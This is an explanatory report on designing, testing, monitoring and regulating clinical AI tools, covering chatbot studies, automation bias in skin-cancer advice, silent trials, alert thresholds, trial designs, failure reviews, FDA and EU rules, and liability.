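Teaching people how to use a chatbot may also help. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave half of 2,113 people in China short lessons on using a health chatbot, such as how to start a conversation. Raters used the transcripts to score participants' awareness of their own health needs, which averaged 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without. People aged 40 or over gained twice as much as younger people. This trial had no usual-care group either.

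A third approach is to have the AI take the medical history, as Google's AMIE does. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE on real patients with urgent problems at a primary care clinic. AMIE's diagnoses and plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors. Supervisors watched the conversations live, a safeguard that someone using a chatbot at home does not have, and they never had to stop one for safety.

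None of these studies shows that people using chatbots reach the right care sooner or recover better. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, found that research on whether people follow a chatbot's advice relies mostly on what they say they would do.

### Lay people and doctors respond differently

Researchers at MIT, Columbia and elsewhere compared how lay people and doctors use AI advice about skin conditions. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed 623 lay people 12 photographs each and asked whether the mark was a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI's prediction was right for ten of the photographs and wrong for two. Participants saw it with one of four kinds of explanation, and their accuracy changed by this many percentage points:

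| Shown with the prediction | When the AI was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The language model's explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. Compared with a confidence level alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If *a* is the share of predictions that are right, the explanations raise overall accuracy when

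4.8*a* > 6.5(1 − *a*)

or when *a* is above about 58%. The AI in the study was right 83% of the time, so the explanations helped on balance.

But the AI mostly helped people to recognise harmless moles, and missing a melanoma is far worse than worrying about a harmless mole. Across all four kinds of explanation, people's accuracy on harmless moles rose by about 11 points, which implies a rise of only about one point on melanomas.

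The 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the skin condition in a photograph. Their accuracy rose from 11.5% to about 33% with the AI, and wrong advice barely affected them. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes them as able to catch the AI's errors, unlike the radiologists in an earlier experiment, who were misled by planted mistakes. But the primary care doctors had so few right answers without the AI that wrong advice could hardly make them worse. They also made little use of good advice. The AI was right on about four-fifths of the photographs, so a doctor who always copied its answer would have been far more accurate.

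Training probably gives some protection, because medical students who did the same task as the doctors followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Zewe reports that the doctors did best when they saw no explanation, but their advantage over doctors who saw a language model's explanation could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues recommend asking users for their own answer before showing the AI's. People tended to defer to the AI more when they saw its answer first, but the order did not affect their final accuracy. For the public, the researchers suggest showing how unsure the AI is about each case, or showing similar photographs instead of a persuasive explanation. For doctors, they suggest a brief reason in routine cases and more evidence when the doctor disagrees with the AI.

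These suggestions are sensible, although the study did not test them as complete designs. Lay people often abandoned a right answer after bad advice, while doctors often did not follow good advice. Doctors therefore need evidence to check the AI's answer against. Members of the public often cannot check it, and may be better served by one clear instruction and a short list of symptoms that mean they should go to hospital at once.

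## How to design and test a deployment

Many of the problems in these deployments were visible before launch. A week of watching nurses take photographs in Thailand would have revealed the poor lighting and slow internet connections. Anyone who checked the specialists' rota in Nashville would have learned that nobody would review CLOT's flags on a Saturday. A hospital can find most such problems by working in this order, which puts the cheaper checks first:

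| Step | Who does it | What should stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision to change and the outcome sought | Clinicians, managers and patients | Nobody would act differently, or no effective action exists |
| 2. Observe and map the existing work | A human factors specialist and front-line staff | The main delay or mistake is somewhere the tool cannot affect |
| 3. Choose the machine's role | The clinical lead, with the developer | Nobody has the time or authority to do the human part |
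| 4. Run a silent trial on local data | The data team, with an ethics board's agreement | The model is inaccurate here, or its data arrive too late |
| 5. Test the interface under realistic load | The staff who will use it | Users miss urgent outputs, or their other work suffers |
| 6. Roll out in stages, with training and feedback | Ward leaders and trainers | Most outputs go unanswered, or harm passes a limit set beforehand |
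| 7. Monitor use, overrides, errors and outcomes | A named owner who can switch the tool off | Results fall below the agreed limits and repairs fail |

### The decision and the existing work

A sepsis model should be designed to support a specific decision, such as whether the nurse should call a doctor to this patient now. *AI as an intervention* recommends starting from the patient outcome and working back to what the model should predict. The team also has to decide who will receive the output, when, and what they will do about it, as *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* advises. For example, a ward might decide that the nurse in charge will examine a flagged patient within 15 minutes, with the aim of reducing emergency transfers to intensive care. It should also choose a measure of possible harm, such as needless antibiotic use.

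The next step is to find out how staff make that decision now. *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a 2021 white paper from Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, distinguishes "work-as-imagined", the work that procedures describe, from "work-as-done", the work that staff actually do. In a task analysis, an observer follows staff through their shifts, including nights and weekends, and records each task, the information it requires, the waits and the workarounds.

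A map can give a team reason to stop a project early. If a ward takes ten minutes to recognise a problem and four hours to get a scan, a faster warning can save ten minutes at most. A map can also show that a task has a second purpose. CIEHF gives the example of an infusion pump that sets its own doses, replacing the check by a second nurse. Nurses also used that check to teach and to discuss the patient.

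Observation is slow and usually covers few people. *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* studied 14 participants in one intensive care unit for heart and chest patients. The unit's leaders helped choose the participants, and privacy rules prohibited video. Findings from such a study are a good guide to that unit but only weak evidence about others.

### The machine's role

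CIEHF divides a task into getting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and a hospital can automate each part to a different degree. An ambulance service might let software listen to emergency calls and suggest a priority, but leave the call handler to accept or reject it. Most clinical AI has one of four roles:

| Role | What people still do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
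| Second reader | Judge the case first, then compare | The comparison takes time, and people may defer to the machine |
| Triage | Examine cases in the order, or with the number of readers, that the machine sets | A case wrongly ranked as low risk gets little attention |
| Background check | Decide as usual, and respond when the machine objects | Too many interruptions |
| Sole decision-maker | Treat the patients it refers, handle failures and check samples | Nobody sees its confident mistakes |

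The right role for an AI depends on the errors it makes and on the staff available. Sweden's risk-based reading of mammograms, for instance, needed a score that could separate high-risk from low-risk examinations. In *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suggest writing down, before any testing, what the AI sees first, which cases go to a person and what should lead that person to overrule the AI. They also suggest setting two thresholds and sending the cases between them to people. Writing the arrangement down lets a later trial test the process itself, because everyone knows what the process was meant to be.

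### Running the model silently

A silent trial can uncover faults that people would not expect from a model's published accuracy. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its c-statistic was 0.90 on stored images but fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, on new patients in a silent trial from August to December 2020. During that trial, the model flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold.

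The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Correcting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The model had been trained on JPEG files, but many of the new images were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs, the c-statistic rose to 0.85. The team then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on other patients, where the c-statistic was 0.91. Testing on other patients is important because a repair can fit the first set of patients too closely.

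Even that result needs careful interpretation, because the sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 54% imply that the model flagged about half of the kidneys and that only about one flag in five was correct. The model might still spare some infants an invasive test, but a hospital that looked only at the c-statistic would probably expect far fewer false alarms.

The number of patients with the condition largely determines how long a silent trial must run. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points either way, the team needs roughly

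1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 61

patients who have the condition. If 5% of patients have it, that means observing about 1,200 patients. For clots as rare as those in CLOT, it means about 9,000 stays.

A silent trial should also record how often data are missing, how late each score arrives and how many alerts staff would have received. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 studies, which mostly reported technical measures and included little about how people would use the tools. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that no formal guidelines for silent trials exist yet. The CANAIRI project is writing some, and its leader would like silent trials to become mandatory.

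American hospitals normally need an ethics board's approval first. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says the review is usually quick, but the board must decide whether the software is legally a medical device, in which case further rules would apply.

### Setting the threshold to fit the staff

The silent trial gives the hospital what it needs to choose a threshold. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and that staff have time to answer 60 alerts. The hospital is considering two thresholds on the same risk score:

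| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 200 | 60 |
| Deteriorating patients flagged | 40 | 30 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 50% |
| Patients found if staff answer 60 alerts at random | 12 | 30 |
| Patients found if staff answer the 60 highest-risk alerts | 30 | 30 |

Setting A has the better sensitivity, but staff who pick its alerts at random will find one patient for every five alerts they answer. If they can answer only 60, they will find 12 patients, compared with 30 under setting B. They will find more patients under A only if they can answer more than 150 alerts.

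Ranking the alerts removes this disadvantage. The 60 patients who score highest under A are the same 60 whom B flags, so staff who start at the top of the list find 30 true cases either way. On a quiet day, when staff can answer 100 alerts, A is slightly better. Its other 140 alerts include ten more true cases, so 40 extra checks should find about three of them, or more if the score ranks these patients well.

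Ranking works best for a list that someone reviews once or twice a day. When alerts arrive one at a time, a nurse at 9 a.m. cannot know whether a more urgent one will come at 10, and a stricter threshold has much the same effect as ranking. Long lists can tire people even when they are ranked. The patients at the top may also be so obviously ill that doctors are already treating them, as happened with many of the Epic model's correct flags. Ranking patients by how much a visit is likely to help them would be better, but that is harder to predict than risk.

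The hospital could also pay for more staff to answer all of A's alerts. This would take 140 more checks than answering B's and would find ten more patients. At ten minutes per check, the extra work comes to about 23 hours.

### Testing with the people who will use it

A developer who demonstrates a tool in a quiet meeting room learns little about how it will work on a busy ward. In a realistic test, nurses or doctors have their usual number of patients, are interrupted as often as they are on the ward, and see some wrong outputs from the tool. The test can take place in a simulation, so that mistakes harm nobody.

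Human factors specialists measure workload by timing each task, seeing how much worse people do it when a second task is added, or asking people to rate the work. The best-known questionnaire, NASA's Task Load Index, covers mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. Even a little extra work matters because clinicians' workload is already so high. CIEHF cites a study of an American emergency department where a doctor might make 4,000 mouse clicks in a busy ten-hour shift. Too little work is also a risk, because people who only watch a machine soon stop paying attention.

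Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, understanding why, and anticipating what will happen next. An AI tool can weaken it by showing a conclusion in place of the data behind it. To test this, researchers stop a simulation without warning, hide the screens and ask a nurse, for example, what the patient's latest blood pressure was, why the alert went off and how the patient will probably be doing in an hour. If nurses using the tool know the risk score but answer the other questions worse than nurses without it, the screen needs to show more of the data.

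Alerts are easily lost at handover between shifts. In Wilson's kidney trial, a click silenced the alert only for the doctor who clicked, so the next doctor might see it again without knowing what a colleague had decided. A better record would show who is responsible for each open alert, what they have done and when someone should look again. The simulation should therefore include a change of shift.

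People also have to take over when the machine fails. CIEHF describes a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983. Automation leaves people with the tasks that designers could not automate, but takes away the practice they need for those tasks. Training should therefore include regular work without the tool and examples of its typical mistakes. Training alone offers limited protection, since the doctors in Pakistan still followed much of the planted bad advice after 20 hours of training.

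### First use on patients

A small live study comes next, on one or two wards. DECIDE-AI, a guideline published in 2022, lists what researchers should report from this stage, which falls between the silent trial and a large comparative one. Its developers surveyed experts in 18 countries, 138 of them in the final round, and settled on 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Among other things, researchers should describe:

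- who used the tool, what training they had and how quickly they improved;
- where in the work they used it, and who made the final decision;
- how often they disagreed with it, and why;
- errors by the model, the equipment or the users, and any harm to patients;
- every change to the tool during the study, and what happened afterwards.

The guideline treats clinicians as study participants alongside patients, because the results depend on both. It allows teams to improve the tool during the study, although such changes would make a large trial hard to interpret. A comparison group is optional because these studies are usually too small to show a difference in outcomes.

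DECIDE-AI covers how to report a study, so a team can follow it completely and still have run a poor one. It leaves out users' trust in the tool and how well they can interpret its output, because the experts knew of no accepted way to measure either.

The hospital can then add wards in stages. Each stage needs a person on the ward who can answer questions, and regular figures on what staff did with the AI's outputs. Penda's managers provided both during their active deployment in Nairobi. Staff also need to hear what happened to the patients, so they can judge later alerts better.

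### Choosing a trial design

Once the process has settled, a larger trial can ask whether patients do better. The designs differ mainly in what else could explain the result:

| Design | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Patients before the launch with those after it | Anything else that changed, as with COMPOSER |
| Randomise patients | Patients with and without the tool on the same wards | Staff treat both groups and may change their care of everyone |
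| Randomise clinicians or clinics | Whole caseloads with and without it | Needs more patients, and a few clinics can differ by chance |
| Stepped wedge | Wards that start at different times, in random order | Trends over time, such as the pandemic during SCREEN |
| Randomise the process | The same model used in two different ways | Cannot show whether the tool beats having none |

The last design, which is rare but useful, gives every site the same version of the model and randomly assigns how each site uses it. Alerts might go to doctors on some wards and to nurses on others, or some clinics might get coaching and others none. Any difference in outcomes must come from the process or from chance. A third group without the tool would show whether either process is better than usual care.

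A factorial trial varies both the model and the process. Suppose an old model catches 50% of ill patients and a new one 65%, and that staff act on 40% of correct alerts when these appear as pop-ups but on 80% when a nurse is responsible for them. The share of ill patients whose alert leads to action would be:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up only | 20% | 26% |
| Responsible nurse | 40% | 52% |

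The new model adds six percentage points with pop-ups and 12 with a responsible nurse, because staff then act on more of what it finds. A trial that tested it only with pop-ups would make it look half as useful as it could be. The process matters more than the model in these invented figures, but the reverse could be true in practice, and it would take a real trial to find out.

Such a trial is difficult to run. Researchers have to randomise whole wards to limit spillover, recruit many hospitals to fill the four groups, and enrol many patients to detect a difference in an outcome such as death.

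### Monitoring and retirement

A model that worked at launch may stop working when a laboratory changes its equipment or a supplier updates the software. The model's owner therefore needs to regularly count eligible patients, scores, alerts, answers, overrides and outcomes. A sudden drop in any of these counts shows where to look first for the cause.

Feedback buttons are a poor measure of what users think of a system. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model built into the patient records of an American academic hospital. Between September 2025 and April 2026, users left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. In the last 19 weeks, about 39% of the rated answers got a thumbs-down. The share of all answers that users disliked could be different, because trainee doctors used the system often but seldom rated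 it, while nurses rated it much more readily.

Override rates are easier to collect, but a falling rate can mean either well-placed trust or less checking, as with the radiologists who looked for lung clots. To tell which, someone has to review a random sample of cases and decide whether staff were right to follow or reject the advice.

A reviewer can find missed cases faster by starting with the patients who deteriorated and checking which of them had no alert. In the threshold example, setting B leaves 940 patients without an alert, and 20 of them deteriorate. Reading 100 of those 940 records at random would find about two of the missed cases, whereas checking all 50 patients who deteriorated would find all 20.

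Successful treatment can make correct alerts look false, so a hospital may want to keep the alerts silent for a small random group of patients. An ethics board should agree to this only while it is unclear whether the alerts help. Once they are known to help, silencing them would withhold a benefit from those patients.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence on how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire their models. The safest course is to decide before launch what result would lead the hospital to switch the tool off, and who can order the shutdown.

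### Reviewing individual failures

Overall statistics seldom show why a particular patient was harmed. Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality meetings, where they review a death or complication to learn from it without blaming anyone. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar meetings for clinical AI, covering near-misses as well as harm.

A clinician first reports what the tool was asked, what it answered, what a safe answer would have been and what happened next. Investigators save the logs and find out which version was running. A group that includes clinicians, software specialists and safety staff then classifies the event in four parts. One of the paper's examples concerns methotrexate, a drug that can be dangerous if a patient who should take it weekly takes it every day:

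1. **Trigger:** the patient's drug history was incomplete, and a pill bottle from elsewhere indicated a daily dose.
2. **Mechanism:** the AI relied on the bottle and did not recognise the danger.
3. **Clinical pathway:** it recommended a dose that could have caused severe harm.
4. **Corrective action:** a fixed rule checks how often the patient should take methotrexate, and a pharmacist reviews high-risk refills.

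The group gives each fix an owner and a deadline. In this case the fix is a simple rule outside the model, which is probably quicker and more reliable than retraining it.

Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications across five such examples, but this is weak support because the examples were illustrations and the reviewers' initials match those of two of the paper's authors. Nobody has yet tested whether the meetings prevent harm. The case for saving evidence is stronger. After an infant died in Nairobi, Penda could not tell whether the clinical officer had seen the red warnings, and therefore whether the display or the officer's response had failed.

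### What regulators ask

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical AI as medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts certain decision-support software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals, so tools that read retinal photographs, mammograms or heart recordings are regulated. To be exempt, software must also advise health professionals and let them review the basis for its advice, so that they do not rely mainly on it.

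The FDA relaxed its reading of this law in January 2026. It had previously objected to software that gave a single recommendation. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), it now intends not to enforce its device rules on such software where only one option is clinically appropriate, though it does not define "clinically appropriate". AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* notes that software predicting an imminent event still counts as a device. That probably includes most alerts for patients about to deteriorate. A language model that comments on a doctor's typed notes may escape regulation if the doctor can see the basis for its comments.

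The exemption depends largely on what the maker intends, so it can apply even if doctors are too busy to review the reasons.

The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends testing regulated devices with the people who will use them. Where a mistake in use could cause serious harm, it suggests testing with at least 15 people from each user group in realistic conditions. Such a test can reveal a confusing screen but is less likely to reveal alert fatigue, which takes weeks to develop.

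The FDA has not yet settled its rules for generative AI medical devices. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a non-binding discussion paper (FDA, 2026), which Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises. Under the proposed approach, the FDA would judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It would test devices somewhat as medicine tests doctors, first on knowledge and safe behaviour and then in real or realistic care. The evidence could range from tests on old patient records, through silent running (where clinicians don't see the output), to a randomised trial. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice.

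The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, overrule an output and stop the system. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the right training and authority. But critics of clinician oversight point out that the power to overrule an output is little use to clinicians who are too busy to check it.

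These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including most medical devices. Until then, those devices still have to meet the existing device rules.

### Who carries the liability and the cost

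Doctors may wonder whether they could be sued for overruling a correct AI or following a wrong one. Under English law, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept the decision and that opinion has a logical basis. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) argues that a model's better average accuracy does not by itself oblige doctors to use or obey it. In Berz's view, that duty arises only when an institution has approved the tool and doctors have enough information to judge its advice in the case before them.

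Some American legal scholars have argued that the law will eventually require doctors in some fields to use a machine that is demonstrably better. English law may reach a similar position, because courts can reject a common practice as illogical, and refusing a well-tested tool could become illogical once hospitals have approved it and guidelines recommend it.

Records matter in both kinds of case. The patient has to prove negligence, which is hard if nobody kept the AI's output. Berz argues that courts may draw conclusions against a hospital or company that failed to keep information it controlled. A tool should therefore save each output automatically and let a doctor record in a few seconds why they overruled it.

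The developer earns money from each sale, while the hospital pays for observers, silent trials, training and the hours staff spend on false alarms. If patients then need less treatment, an insurer may get the savings. A hospital that waits can also learn from another hospital's trial without paying for it. Each hospital therefore has a reason to test too little.

It seems fair for hospitals to pay for checks that depend on their own equipment and staff, and for developers or public funders to pay for trials whose results many hospitals can use. Insurers could also refuse to pay extra for a tool until such a trial has been done. American Medicare paid extra for the older mammography software without waiting for one.

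### Whether testing delays useful tools

The strictest tests take years, and patients may die before a good tool reaches them. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) records complaints that the FDA's earlier rules on decision support held back innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools, though it accepts that rules can also be too loose.

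HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices for clinical effectiveness. Trials of patient benefit therefore cannot have delayed many devices so far.

Still, the objection is sometimes right, and a rough calculation shows when. Suppose a good tool would save one life a month at a hospital and a bad one would cause one extra death every two months. A three-month test would show whether a tool was good or bad. Without the test, the hospital would take two years to notice that a tool was bad.

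| Chance that the tool is good | Expected lives lost by waiting | Expected lives saved by avoiding a bad tool |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 × 1 × 3 = 2.1 | 0.3 × 0.5 × 24 = 3.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 × 1 × 3 = 2.7 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 24 = 1.2 |

The test is worth the wait at 70% but not at 90%, assuming the hospital would take two years to notice harm. If it would take only three months, launching at once would be better in both rows.

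Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a similar trade-off, in which it would accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. That could bring good tools to patients sooner, but only if the monitoring works. A difference of half a death a month would be almost impossible to detect at one hospital within three months, so hospitals would have to pool their results and include a comparison group.

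Much of the testing need not delay the deployment. A silent trial can run while the hospital negotiates the contract and trains its staff. Few hospitals can train every ward in the same week, so some wards have to wait anyway. If the hospital chooses their order at random, as the Saudi hospitals did with SCREEN, it gets a randomised trial without delaying the last ward.
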